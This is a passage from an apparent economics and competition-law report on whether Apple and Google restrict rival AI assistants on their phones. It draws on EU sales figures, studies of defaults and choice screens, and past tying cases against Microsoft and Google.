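The government accepts that iPhones and Galaxies compete, but alleges that Apple weakens that competition by making the iPhone hard to leave. Its examples include limits on cross-platform messaging, on other companies' smartwatches and on "super apps", which run many smaller programs and work the same way on any phone. An assistant that orders from many companies on any phone would similarly make the iPhone easier to leave. If the government proves its theory, Apple could hardly cite competition between phones as proof that its treatment of assistants does no harm.

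The theory would not apply easily to Google in the United States, where Android has less than half of phone sales and Google makes few of the phones.

### Glasses and other new devices

An AI company that cannot get the access it wants on a phone might build its own device. In 2025, OpenAI bought io, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Apple evidently takes the effort seriously, since it sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used stolen information to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*).

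Meta is further ahead in sales. EssilorLuxottica, which makes AI glasses with Meta under the Ray-Ban and Oakley names, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Phone makers shipped about 36 times as many phones in one poor quarter of 2026. The glasses also depend on a phone for setup through an app and for a connection away from home, so Apple and Google control part of what the glasses can do.

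A device from OpenAI would have its own microphone and button, so users could start the assistant directly. But it would not by itself have their messages, their calendars or the apps that hold their order histories. To reach those, OpenAI would need the phone's operating system or separate agreements with many companies. New devices give today's phone users little to switch to. They are a plausible long-run threat to the phone, though, and fear of them may give Apple and Google a reason to restrict rivals, as in Carlton and Waldman's model of a complement that grows into a platform.

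### What European sales could reveal

The best available test of whether assistants sell phones began when Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the EU. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) describes the dispute over who caused the delay, but the cause doesn't affect the test. Apple says EU customers can still use Siri AI on a Mac, so the iPhone is the product affected. The delay should last through the Christmas season. In October, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reported that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg considered a delay of about five months the best case.

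Counterpoint's estimates for Europe show no mass move away from the iPhone so far. MacTech (2026) reports the estimates for the second quarter, and Sellers (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimates in *iPhone sales in Europe dipped 18% year-over-year in the third quarter*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Change in all phone shipments in a year | Apple's share a year earlier | Apple's share | Samsung's share |
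|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −10% | 31% | 34% | 34% |
| Third | −18% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

The 18% in Sellers' title is the fall in the whole market. Apple's shipments fell by only about 6% because its share rose from 27% to 31% (0.82 × 31 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.94). This was still Apple's first fall in Europe since early 2024. Sellers gives other reasons for it, including higher prices, a weak economy, an October release for Apple's folding phone and a delay of the basic new iPhone to 2027.

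The third quarter is a poor test because Siri AI was available outside the EU only in the last two weeks. The figures also cover countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, where iPhone owners got the new assistant.

Figures for the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 will be more useful if someone publishes them separately for the two groups of countries. An analyst could then compare the change in Apple's share in the EU with the change in the United Kingdom, which has the same phones and many of the same economic problems. If Apple gained two points in the United Kingdom and lost one in the EU, the missing assistant might account for up to three points of the difference. Omdia (2026) counted 134.2 million phones shipped in Europe outside Russia in 2025, so one point of share across that region equals about 1.3 million phones a year.

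If Apple loses almost no customers in the EU, the claim that competition protects rival assistants will be hard to defend. Buyers who do not mind the lack of Apple's own assistant are unlikely to leave because ChatGPT has less access than Siri. A large loss would show that people do choose phones for their built-in assistants, and it would give Apple a strong commercial reason to settle with the Commission. It would be weaker evidence that buyers care how the phone treats other companies' assistants.

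Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes to Android that the European Commission ordered. Android phones in the EU should then offer rival assistants access that they may not have elsewhere. If this openness sells phones, Android should gain on the iPhone in the EU compared with similar countries. The result will be hard to interpret if Siri AI is still missing from EU iPhones, because its absence would also give Android an advantage.

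Without waiting for sales figures, researchers can show people pairs of phones that differ in price, battery life and which assistants work fully on them, then use the choices to calculate how much people value each feature. The most important answers come from people who are undecided between an iPhone and an Android phone, because their choices limit what the platform owner can charge. Apple and Google probably already have such studies, and the government can demand Apple's in the New Jersey case.

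## How much defaults and built-in access decide which assistant people use

Even people who would never switch phones to get a different assistant have to choose which one to use on the phone they own. Critics of platform owners say people usually use the built-in assistant because it is already there. Researchers have barely begun to measure this for AI assistants, so most of the evidence comes from search engines and browsers, where Google's and Microsoft's products have long been the defaults.

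### Paying people to try Bing

Google handles about nine in ten web searches worldwide. It may be the best search engine, but people may also not bother to change the default, or may wrongly believe that the alternatives are worse. To separate these explanations, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with American computer users in the spring of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 kept it for the full two months. About 96% were Google users, whom the researchers randomly divided into four groups.

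| Group | Instruction or offer | Bing's share of searches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Advice on changing bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | Choose a default search engine, with step-by-step help | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then choose again | 22% |
| Default Change | $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later prompt | About 40% |

People in the Active Choice group had to choose a search engine and received help carrying out their choice, so neither effort nor forgetfulness could keep them on Google. Only 1.2% switched to Bing. The Switch Bonus group faced the same choice after two weeks with Bing, and many more stayed with it. Since the groups otherwise differed only in their experience with Bing, Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google users underestimate Bing until they have used it.

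The Default Change group also tried Bing, but nobody asked them to choose afterwards. Some stayed with it through inertia. In an exit survey of group members still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. The gap between 40% and 22% overstates the inertia, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Among those who accepted, Bing's share after two months was 46% in the Default Change group and 35% in the Switch Bonus group.

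Many people cared little which search engine they used. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought its share to 31% during those weeks. Others strongly preferred Google, and about a quarter of searches stayed there even when the offer was $25.

Participants also rated the two engines before and after trying Bing, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Among people who accepted $10, the average rating for overall quality rose from −1.43 to about −0.90, so they still preferred Google, but by less. Their average rating for AI chat rose from −0.34 to about 0.30, a slight preference for Bing after two weeks. These results come from only 156 people and the AI products of 2024, but they suggest that people can misjudge an AI service they have not tried.

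The extension secretly made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. They noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Allcott and colleagues also used Bing's own records to estimate that Google's data on searches and clicks would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest. If it is roughly right, a search engine kept out of the default position is hurt less by missing data than by having no chance to show people what it can do.

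Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to build a model in which about 34% of users never reconsider the default. They then predicted how several policies would change Bing's share of American desktop search, which starts at 11% in the model.

| Policy | Change in Bing's share | Effect on each consumer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 points | Small gain |
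| No inertia and no mistaken beliefs about quality | +13 points | Gain of $6 |
| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Bing as the default, then a choice screen later | +15 points | Almost none |

The default strongly affects which search engine people use, but most Google users prefer Google. Making Bing the default everywhere would switch many people who would strongly dislike the change but never undo it. The delayed choice screen works better because it gives people some experience before they choose.

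The experiment covered only desktop computers, and Allcott and colleagues say switching may be harder on phones. Paid survey takers may also respond more readily to small payments than other people. One of the researchers has done litigation consulting for Google, three others previously worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

### Choice screens in Europe

European regulators have tried several times to weaken defaults by making people choose. In 2010 Microsoft began showing Windows users in the EU a list of browsers. In 2020 Google added a similar screen for search engines to new Android phones in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Since March 2024 the DMA has required choice screens on iPhones and Android phones.

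Researchers estimate the effects by comparing countries that received a screen with countries that did not. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) studies the 2020 screen and two stronger remedies in Russia and Turkey. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) studies the Windows screen and the DMA.

| Remedy | Who it reached | Estimated effect |
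|---|---|---|
| Windows browser screen, EU, 2010 | Windows users | Internet Explorer down about 2 points |
| Android search screen, EEA, 2020 | Buyers of new Android phones | Google down less than 1 point |
| Russian remedy | All Android users | Google down more than 10 points |
| Turkish remedy | Phone makers, who could choose another default | Google down more than 10 points |
| DMA screens, EU, 2024 | iPhone users and buyers of new Android phones | Google search down 0.6 points, Chrome down 1.8 points |

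To estimate the DMA's effect, Vasquez Duque used web traffic data up to early 2025. He used the pattern in other rich countries to predict Google's share in each EU country without the law, then subtracted that prediction from the actual share. He concludes that people mostly chose Google again because they like it. Evidence from the Windows browser choice screen supports this reading, since users were already leaving Internet Explorer everywhere, whether or not they saw the screen.

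In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared daily users of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries. From the fifteenth month after the rules of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) began, Firefox had 113% more daily users on EU iPhones than it would otherwise have had, and 12% more on Android. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

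These findings are compatible because Firefox started small. If a browser has 1% of iPhone browsing, growth of 113% takes it to 2.13%, which matters a great deal to the browser but has little effect on the company that holds the other 98%. Vasquez Duque found that neither Firefox nor Opera gained as much as half a percentage point across the whole market. His data also stop before the period in which Akesson and colleagues found the largest effect.

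Akesson and colleagues think the iPhone result was larger because more people saw the screen. Apple showed it to everyone who opened its Safari browser on an updated iPhone, while Google showed it mainly on new Android phones. On iPhones, Firefox use was about 12% higher in the first month and 59% higher in the tenth, when Apple released a version of iOS that no longer let people put off the choice. By the thirteenth month it was 98% higher. The timing suggests that the stricter design helped, although they did not test it separately.

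In the working-paper version of their study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) calculated that even putting the 2020 choice screen on every Android phone in the EEA would have reduced Google's search share by only about three percentage points.

The Russian and Turkish remedies did more, and Decarolis and colleagues attribute this partly to the strength of a local rival, Yandex. Russian users chose from a short list that included Yandex, which they already knew. Turkey used no choice screen. Its competition authority stopped Google from reserving the default position for itself in its contracts with phone makers, and Huawei, a popular brand there, made Yandex the default. Users who didn't change the setting became Yandex users, much as Allcott's participants became Bing users.

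Mozilla argues that people stay with a browser they have picked for themselves. Its *Six Million Selections Later* says that people have chosen Firefox more than six million times through DMA choice screens and that retention is five times higher when they choose it that way. This comparison does not show that choosing a browser makes people stay with it, because people who pick Firefox from a list may have wanted it already, while some who download it from an app store are only curious.

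Removing a shortcut to the platform owner's service can do even less than a choice screen. In January 2024, Google stopped linking the map in its desktop search results to Google Maps for EU users, to comply with the DMA. Pape and Rossi (2026), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, compared 25 EU countries with 27 others over the following year. Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% as people looked for the service they already knew. Total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and there was no gain for Bing Maps. Google had removed the link without replacing it with other map services, so the change did not introduce users to alternatives.

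### What Google's payments imply

The amount a company will pay for a default position shows how much it thinks the position is worth. Allcott and colleagues cite a court finding that Google spends $26 billion a year on default positions in browsers and on Android phones. Decarolis and colleagues report that when the US government sued Google in 2020, it put Apple's share at $8 billion to $12 billion a year, or 15–20% of Apple's worldwide net income. Apple's share later passed $20 billion.

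The share of search revenue that Google pays, about 36% in Apple's case, is more informative than the total. If the searches covered by the agreement bring in $100, Google keeps $64. Without the agreement, Google would keep all the revenue from people who still used Google. If Google was comparing only these two amounts, the agreement made sense only if it expected to lose more than 36% of that revenue without it.

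Allcott and colleagues' predictions make such a loss believable. If Bing were the default on every browser, Google's share of American desktop search would fall from 89% to 50%, a loss of 44% of its searches. A choice screen in Chrome would reduce Google's share by only 1.3 points. Google therefore had good reason to pay Apple to keep another company from becoming the default, but very little reason to pay so much just to avoid a choice screen. The comparison is rough because the estimates are for computers and the agreement mostly concerns phones. Google may also have been paying for other benefits, such as Apple not building its own search engine.

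These sums are evidence that a default moves users, but not that users are unhappy with the result, since the same predictions show that consumers would be worse off if Bing took Google's place.

Google also pays for its assistant's position. A Google executive testified in the search case in April 2025 that the company had begun in January to pay Samsung, the largest Android phone maker, to install Gemini on its phones. The payment suggests that Google expected the position to bring it users, and that controlling Android did not by itself secure it.

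### When a platform owner launches a competing app

Defaults affect which product people use today. When a platform owner enters a market, it can also change how hard the other companies there work on their products, and so what people can choose later. Three well-known studies of this effect reached different conclusions.

Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, studied how Android app developers responded when Google became likely to launch a competing app, and after it did. The developers updated the affected apps less and raised their prices. They also moved some of their effort to new apps and to apps that Google had not challenged. Wen and Zhu think this shift may even reduce waste, because many of the affected apps did much the same thing.

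Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* They used the 2015 launch of Google Photos as a natural experiment, following 6,620 Android apps over time. Developers of photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than developers of similar apps outside photography. Foerderer and colleagues think the launch drew attention to photography apps in general, which brought their developers new customers and feedback. Larger developers with several products benefited most.

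Zhu and Liu (2018) studied Amazon's online shop rather than a phone in *Competing with Complementors*. They tracked more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered there and found that, ten months later, Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them itself, tending to pick the successful ones. Shipping costs for those products fell and demand rose, but the affected sellers became less likely to expand their business on Amazon.

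The studies disagree partly because they examined different actions by Google and Amazon. Google Photos was a single, much-publicised launch in a category where people use several apps, so a person might store her pictures with Google and still edit them in another app. An independent seller on Amazon offers the same item as Amazon, and the customer buys it only once. Wen and Zhu covered many kinds of app, including those where Google's version made the others unnecessary. The researchers also measured at different times. A developer who fears a competitor may cut back at once, while extra attention brings benefits only after the launch.

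For assistants, the Google Photos result is encouraging only while people use several side by side. Gemini's arrival on Android phones may make more people curious about AI and lead some of them to ChatGPT. But a company whose assistant cannot place an order on the phone has less reason to work on that ability, which is the kind of retreat Wen and Zhu observed. The three studies measure what happens when the platform owner enters a market, so they don't show how much worse the effect would be if the owner also withheld technical access from rivals.

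### Assistants with and without a phone

ChatGPT became the most widely used AI assistant even though OpenAI had no phone or operating system of its own. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from more than 800 million in October 2025. According to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Alphabet announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

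Comparing the two totals directly is misleading because OpenAI's counts people who used the service within a week and Gemini's counts those who used it within a month. Someone who opens Gemini on the first of each month is a monthly user all year, but a weekly user in only about one week in four. If, hypothetically, 60% of Gemini's monthly users opened it in a typical week, it would have 600 million weekly users, half of OpenAI's number. OpenAI's monthly total cannot be lower than its weekly one, so it leads by at least 200 million people on a monthly count.

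The totals also don't show how people reached the assistant. A Galaxy owner who holds down a button and gets Gemini by accident differs from an iPhone owner who downloaded the app. To measure the value of the built-in position, a researcher would need Google's separate counts for the button, the wake word and the app icon, and for Android phones and iPhones.

Growth rates are weak evidence that built-in access adds few users. OpenAI's user total rose by almost 50% in about a year, and Gemini's by 54%. Gemini grew only slightly faster, and from a smaller base, even though it replaced Google's older assistant on many Android phones during that time. Google also improved its models over the same period, which should have brought in users too, so built-in access probably explains little of the difference. But ChatGPT might have grown much faster if Gemini had not been on so many phones, and nobody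 can observe that.

Earlier built-in assistants did badly. Microsoft included Cortana in Windows 10 in 2015, which put it on hundreds of millions of computers, but withdrew the Windows app in 2023. Samsung gave its assistant, Bixby, a dedicated button on the Galaxy S8 in 2017. Many owners wanted the button to do something else, and Samsung later let them change it. On the Galaxy S25, in 2025, holding the side button opened Gemini instead of Bixby.

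Microsoft's Copilot is a better test because it has used good models, largely from OpenAI. It comes with Windows, which runs on more than a billion devices. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's whole family of Copilots had 150 million monthly users. That total includes programmers and office workers whose employers pay for Copilot, so fewer people used the version that comes with Windows. ChatGPT had more than five times that total in a typical week of the same month. Differences between the models cannot explain much of this gap. People were in the habit of going to ChatGPT, and on a computer its website is as easy to open as Copilot.

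These cases are strong evidence that being built in does not guarantee an assistant will win. They fit what Allcott and colleagues found about experience, since a default gives people a chance to try a product, and those who are paying attention will leave if they find it poor. However, Cortana and Bixby were weak products, and Copilot could do little on Windows that ChatGPT could not. None of them resembles a good assistant that can also do things on the phone that its competitors cannot.

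The search default may be turning into a default for AI. According to Scott Morton, Google announced in May 2026 that an AI experience would replace its traditional search results, with answers designed to keep people on the page. Anyone who types a question into the browser's search box then gets an AI answer from Google without choosing an assistant. The evidence from Bing is most relevant to this kind of use, since the Google users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had made about 98% of their searches on Google before it began.

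### Answering questions and acting on the phone

How well an assistant performs tasks inside other apps depends partly on its access to them, so requiring people to choose an assistant would not be enough to help a rival whose access the operating system restricts.

Allcott and colleagues' model of search can show how the two remedies interact. In simplified form, a rival's share is the proportion of people who ever reconsider the default times the proportion of those people who prefer the rival. Their estimate implies that 66% reconsider. Suppose 20% of people would prefer a rival assistant that cannot act in other apps, and 60% would prefer it if it had full access.

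| | Rival cannot act in other apps | Rival has full access |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in assistant is the default | 13% | 40% |
| Everyone has to choose | 20% | 60% |

In this example, a choice screen adds 7 points to the rival's share when the rival lacks access and 20 points when it has access. Opening access adds 27 points even if the default doesn't change. The percentages of people who prefer the rival are invented, and the figure for inattention comes from desktop search. The example also assumes that each person uses only one assistant, but someone might write with Claude and order dinner with Gemini, in which case access would decide only which assistant they use to order dinner.

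A choice screen for assistants could move more people than the ones for search did. Vasquez Duque notes that the DMA's provision on choice screens covers virtual assistants as well as browsers and search engines. Decarolis and colleagues found that rivals gained most where local users already knew and liked them. Phone owners know ChatGPT far better than most of the search engines on the European lists, and many of those who saw it on a choice screen would already have used it. ChatGPT would therefore not face the main obstacle Bing did, at least for answering questions.

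People have had no chance to see rival assistants act on their phones. An Android owner may have watched Gemini complete an order, but she has never seen ChatGPT do it, because Android did not allow it. If Google opens these functions to rivals in 2027, she may keep assuming that only Gemini can use them, as Google users kept assuming that Bing was poor. In that case, rivals would benefit less than if they had received the same technical access earlier.

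Scott Morton predicts that the reserved functions could tip the market for AI services to Google, but she offers no data on how people use assistants. Her argument is plausible for ordering and booking, if people will trust any assistant to buy things for them. If most requests are still questions, built-in access will decide only a small part of the market.

The European Commission's order on Android should allow a direct test of whether access decides which assistant people use. Once Google has opened the functions in the EU, researchers could use the method that Akesson and colleagues applied to Firefox, comparing how often people in the EU and the United Kingdom use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Android phones before and after the change. They would need to count questions and completed tasks separately. If access does decide, rivals' share of completed tasks should rise in the EU, while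 their share of questions should change little. Results from the first few months could mislead in either direction. Firefox's gain on the iPhone was nearly ten times as large after 15 months as in the first month, and people will also need time to discover what the assistants can newly do.

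## How courts and regulators judged earlier software bundles

Long before AI assistants, Microsoft and Google bundled a browser, a media player and a search app with their operating systems, and competitors complained. American and European courts asked much the same questions about these bundles but differed over which side had to prove what, a difference that would matter in a dispute about assistants.

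### The automatic rule against tying

American courts traditionally condemned a tie without weighing its benefits if it met a fixed set of conditions. The Supreme Court restated them in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans had agreed to use a single firm of anaesthetists for all its operations, and Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist it turned away, sued. He had to show that:

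1. the hospital was selling two separate products, the use of its operating rooms and anaesthesia;
2. it had market power over operating rooms;
3. patients could not have one without the other;
4. the tie affected a substantial amount of trade in anaesthesia.

The Court decided that two products are separate if enough customers want to choose the second one on its own. Hyde met that condition because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist. He lost because the hospital didn't have enough market power, as 70% of patients living in the parish went to other hospitals. Four of the nine justices wanted to abolish the automatic rule and weigh each tie's harm against its benefits.

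A built-in assistant would easily count as a separate product, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, which does not come from the company that controls their phone. Apple and Google would dispute their market power over phones and argue that users are not forced to take a free assistant they can ignore. If they lost on both points, the rule would leave them little room to argue that most users like having the assistant built in.

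### The browser in Windows

In the 1990s Microsoft supplied more than 95% of the operating systems for PCs with Intel-type processors. Netscape's Navigator browser threatened that position because developers could write programs to run in the browser on any computer, which would give people less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and stopped PC makers from removing it.

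In 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, tried to monopolise browsers and tied Internet Explorer to Windows. He ordered the company's break-up. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously reversed part of his ruling. It largely upheld the finding about the Windows monopoly, but it reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, cancelled the break-up and sent the tying claim back to the lower court.

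On the Windows monopoly charge, the government first had to show that Microsoft's conduct harmed competition as a whole, not just Netscape. If Microsoft then pointed to a genuine benefit of that conduct, the government had to rebut that claim or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

| What Microsoft did | Its justification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped PC makers from removing Internet Explorer's icon or changing how Windows started | Its copyright in Windows | Illegal, apart from one restriction |
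| Left Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs | None specific | Illegal |
| Mixed browser code with essential Windows code, so that deleting one damaged the other | None specific | Illegal |
| Made Windows ignore the user's default browser for some functions | Those functions needed features that Navigator lacked | Lawful, because the government did not rebut the reason |

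The judges flatly rejected the copyright argument, comparing it to the claim that a person cannot be liable for what he does with his own baseball bat. But they accepted a specific technical reason that the government did not rebut. An American court might therefore excuse a platform owner that reserves a function for its own assistant if the owner gives a technical reason that the plaintiff cannot rebut.

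The government only had to show that shutting out a new threat like the browser seemed reasonably capable of helping Microsoft keep its monopoly, not that browsers would have displaced Windows. Otherwise a monopolist could legally crush any rival too new to prove what it might become. This part of the opinion would help an AI company most, because the company could argue that assistants threaten phone operating systems as browsers once threatened Windows. The company would still have to show that the platform owner has a monopoly, which would be harder against Google than against Apple.

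The D.C. Circuit refused to apply the automatic rule to the tying claim. Its decision covered platform software, which is software that other companies' programs run on. The separate-products condition from *Jefferson Parish* depends on whether customers have been buying the products separately, so the first company to combine two products in a useful way would probably fail it. Other makers of operating systems also included browsers, which suggested that the combination had benefits. Developers also benefited because they could rely on every Windows computer having the browser's functions. The judges told the lower court to weigh these benefits against the harm to competition in browsers. The Ninth Circuit later took the same approach in Epic's case over Apple's App Store.

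The new test made the tying claim hard to win. The government had failed to define a browser market at the first trial, and the appeals court barred it from using any theory of harm that needed one. The government dropped the claim in September 2001 and settled. The settlement, which a new judge approved in 2002, let PC makers and users hide Internet Explorer and choose another default browser. Microsoft also had to publish the Windows interfaces that its browser and media player used, but it could leave Internet Explorer's code in Windows. The settlement came too late for Netscape, whose owner, AOL, disbanded the browser team in 2003.

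A tying claim over an assistant would face the same difficulty. The plaintiff would have to define a market for assistants, although people use them for tasks as different as writing essays and ordering dinner, and show that the harm in that market outweighs the convenience of having an assistant built in.

### Windows without the media player

In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for building Windows Media Player into Windows and for withholding technical information that rivals needed to make their office-server software work smoothly with Windows PCs. The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, upheld both findings of abuse in September 2007.

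Its judgment set out the European test for tying, which the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) in the Google Android case repeats:

1. The two products are separate.
2. The company is dominant in the market for the first.
3. Customers cannot get the first without the second.
4. The practice forecloses competition.
5. The company has no objective justification for it.

The conditions about separate products, market power and customer choice resemble those in *Jefferson Parish*, but the Commission could not assume that this kind of tie was harmful and had to examine its effects closely. Rivals such as RealNetworks could still offer their players for download, but Microsoft's player was on almost every new PC, so publishers of music and video had a reason to use formats it could play. This made the player more useful and gave publishers more reason to favour it. The court rejected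 Microsoft's argument that nobody had to use the player or pay extra for it.

As a remedy, the European Commission required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player. Microsoft first proposed calling it "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition", but the Commission objected. Microsoft then released it as Windows XP N at the same price as the ordinary version, so PC makers had no reason to choose the version with fewer features. By spring 2006, Windows XP N had sold fewer than 2,000 copies, compared with more than 35 million copies of ordinary Windows XP in Europe.

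An Android phone without Gemini at the same price would probably sell about as badly. Removing Gemini also would not help a rival assistant that cannot read the screen or operate other apps, because the rival would not gain Gemini's access.

The remedy for the withheld server information had more effect, although it took years and close supervision. In 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft a further €899 million, which a court later cut to €860 million, for charging too much for the information. By the time of that fine, the developers of Samba, a free alternative to Microsoft's server software, had obtained the information for a single payment of €10,000. The equivalent remedy for AI assistants is an order to give competing assistants access to the functions that the built-in assistant uses.

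### Search and Chrome on Android

The Google Android case began with a complaint in March 2013 by FairSearch, an association of technology companies. In July 2018 the Commission decided that four practices were abuses:

| Google's condition | Period | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Makers that wanted the Play Store had to install the Search app | 2011–2018 | Upheld |
| Makers that wanted the Play Store and Search had to install Chrome | 2012–2018 | Upheld |
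| Makers that wanted Google's apps could not sell any phone with an unapproved version of Android | 2011–2018 | Upheld |
| Makers and phone networks got a share of search revenue only if no phone in an agreed range carried a rival search app | 2011–2014 | Annulled |

Google did not deny that people favour pre-installed apps to some degree. It argued that device makers could install rival apps too, that users could easily download them, and that people chose Google because it was better.

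The General Court's 2022 ruling relied on what had happened in practice. Between 2011 and 2016, more than half the Android phones sold in Europe with Google's apps were covered by revenue deals that ruled out a rival search app. Users could download rival apps easily and for free, but too few did to offset Google's advantage. Chrome did not allow another search service as its default, and it accounted for about 75% of European use of mobile browsers that run on more than one operating system. Phone makers broadly agreed that prominent placement or a default setting increases an app's use.

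In July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld this reasoning and settled three questions of proof.

The court first held that once the Commission had shown that pre-installation distorted people's choices, the Commission did not have to work out how much of Google's success came from having better products. Google had to prove that quality explained the lack of downloads of rival apps, and it had not. This burden matters because the effects of pre-installation and quality are hard to separate. An experiment like the one by Allcott and colleagues might help a company in Google's position, but the company would have to produce it.

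The Commission also did not have to model what the market would have looked like without Google's conditions. It has to show a causal link between the conduct and the harm, but it may use any evidence that establishes one. It need only prove that the conduct was capable of excluding rivals, not that it actually excluded them.

Finally, the Commission did not have to show that the conditions could shut out a rival as efficient as Google. That test suits payments better than pre-installation. Suppose a maker sells 100 phones, each of which brings in $50 of search revenue, and Google pays the maker $20 per phone if none of them carries a rival search app. A rival wants its app on ten of the phones and expects to earn $250 by winning half their searches. If the maker agrees, it loses all $2,000 from Google, so even an equally efficient rival could not afford to compensate it. If Google withheld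 its payment only on those ten phones, the maker would lose $200, which the rival could cover.

The Commission tested whether Google's payments could shut out an equally efficient rival, but the General Court found four errors in its reasoning and annulled that part of the decision. The court also found that the Commission had overstated how much of the market the payments covered. For pre-installation, the Court of Justice held that such a test makes little sense where network effects and other barriers may prevent an equally efficient rival from emerging.

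Google said it could give Android away only because Search and Chrome earned money, but the General Court found that it had not shown it needed the conditions to recover its costs. Google also defended its ban on unapproved versions of Android as protection against incompatible phones. The Commission accepted compatibility rules for phones with Google's apps and objected only to applying the ban to phones without those apps. Six of the largest phone makers had refused to build phones with Amazon's Fire OS, an unapproved version of Android, citing their agreements with Google.

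The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. It multiplied 11% of Google's relevant European sales in 2017 by about 7.5 years, then added another 11% of those sales as a deterrent. The total implies that those sales were about €4.6 billion. The General Court cut the fine by 5%, to €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice upheld that amount.

Google had to end the conditions within 90 days of the 2018 decision. It began licensing Search and Chrome separately in Europe and charging device makers for the package that included the Play Store. Its later choice screen shifted less than one percentage point of search share, so the remedy did little for rival search engines.

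If the Commission brought a similar case about Gemini, several elements would be in dispute. Google paid Samsung to install Gemini, which suggests that its licences did not require makers to take it. If so, the Commission would have to argue that the tie lies in the operating system, where some functions are available only with Gemini. Download data would also help the Commission less than it did for search, because ChatGPT leads in Europe without a built-in position. The Commission could reply that rivals had no chance to compete in operating other apps. Under the July judgment, it would not have to wait until they had lost that market.

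### A charging app that Google kept off the dashboard

Android Auto shows a phone's apps on a car's built-in screen. Google launched it in 2015 and later gave developers of music and messaging apps templates, ready-made designs that let their apps work with it. In September 2018, the Italian company Enel X, which ran more than 60% of the country's charging stations for electric cars, asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, its app for finding, booking and paying for charging.

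Google refused to let a charging app use the car's screen, first because it had no template for such apps and later because of security and the resources needed to make one. According to Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU* (2025), Google's own Maps and Waze were the only navigation apps that could use the screen at the time. Google published a trial template for charging apps in October 2020. In April 2021 the Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million for the delay.

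Google relied on *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company has to share such a network only if, among other things, the other company cannot do business without it. JuicePass worked on the phone itself, so it would not have met that condition. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the Court had already limited *Bronner* by not applying it to a Lithuanian railway that destroyed an asset, or to Google's treatment of rival shopping services, where the dispute was about how those services could use Google's platform.

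In February 2025 the Court of Justice made a further exception. Its summary of the judgment, *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025), explains that *Bronner* protects a company that built something for its own business. If the company built a platform for others to use as well, refusing access can be an abuse even when access would only make the other company's app more attractive. Forcing the company to admit one more user does not fundamentally change the business model of a platform it has already opened.

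Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Android Auto* (2025) describes this as a gradual move "from indispensable to convenient". Critics can fairly object that a company may now be safer if it never opens its platform. Farrell and Weiser's example of option value shows how such a rule can discourage companies from opening their platforms.

Google also argued that very few people were affected, because only 0.04% of Italian cars were electric when Enel X asked for access, as Arnold & Porter reports. Enel X and its competitors had also kept growing without access. The Court replied that this growth could be evidence that the refusal was harmless, but did not rule out harm, because they might have grown faster with access. A regulator does not need to define the affected market precisely if that market is new or changing quickly. This would help an AI company seeking access in Europe, because the boundaries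 of the market for assistants are still unclear.

The Court allowed the platform owner to refuse access only if it proves that access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or that making a template is technically impossible. Difficulty, cost and a shortage of engineers do not justify a refusal, but they can justify taking a reasonable time to provide access. The owner may also charge a fair and proportionate fee.

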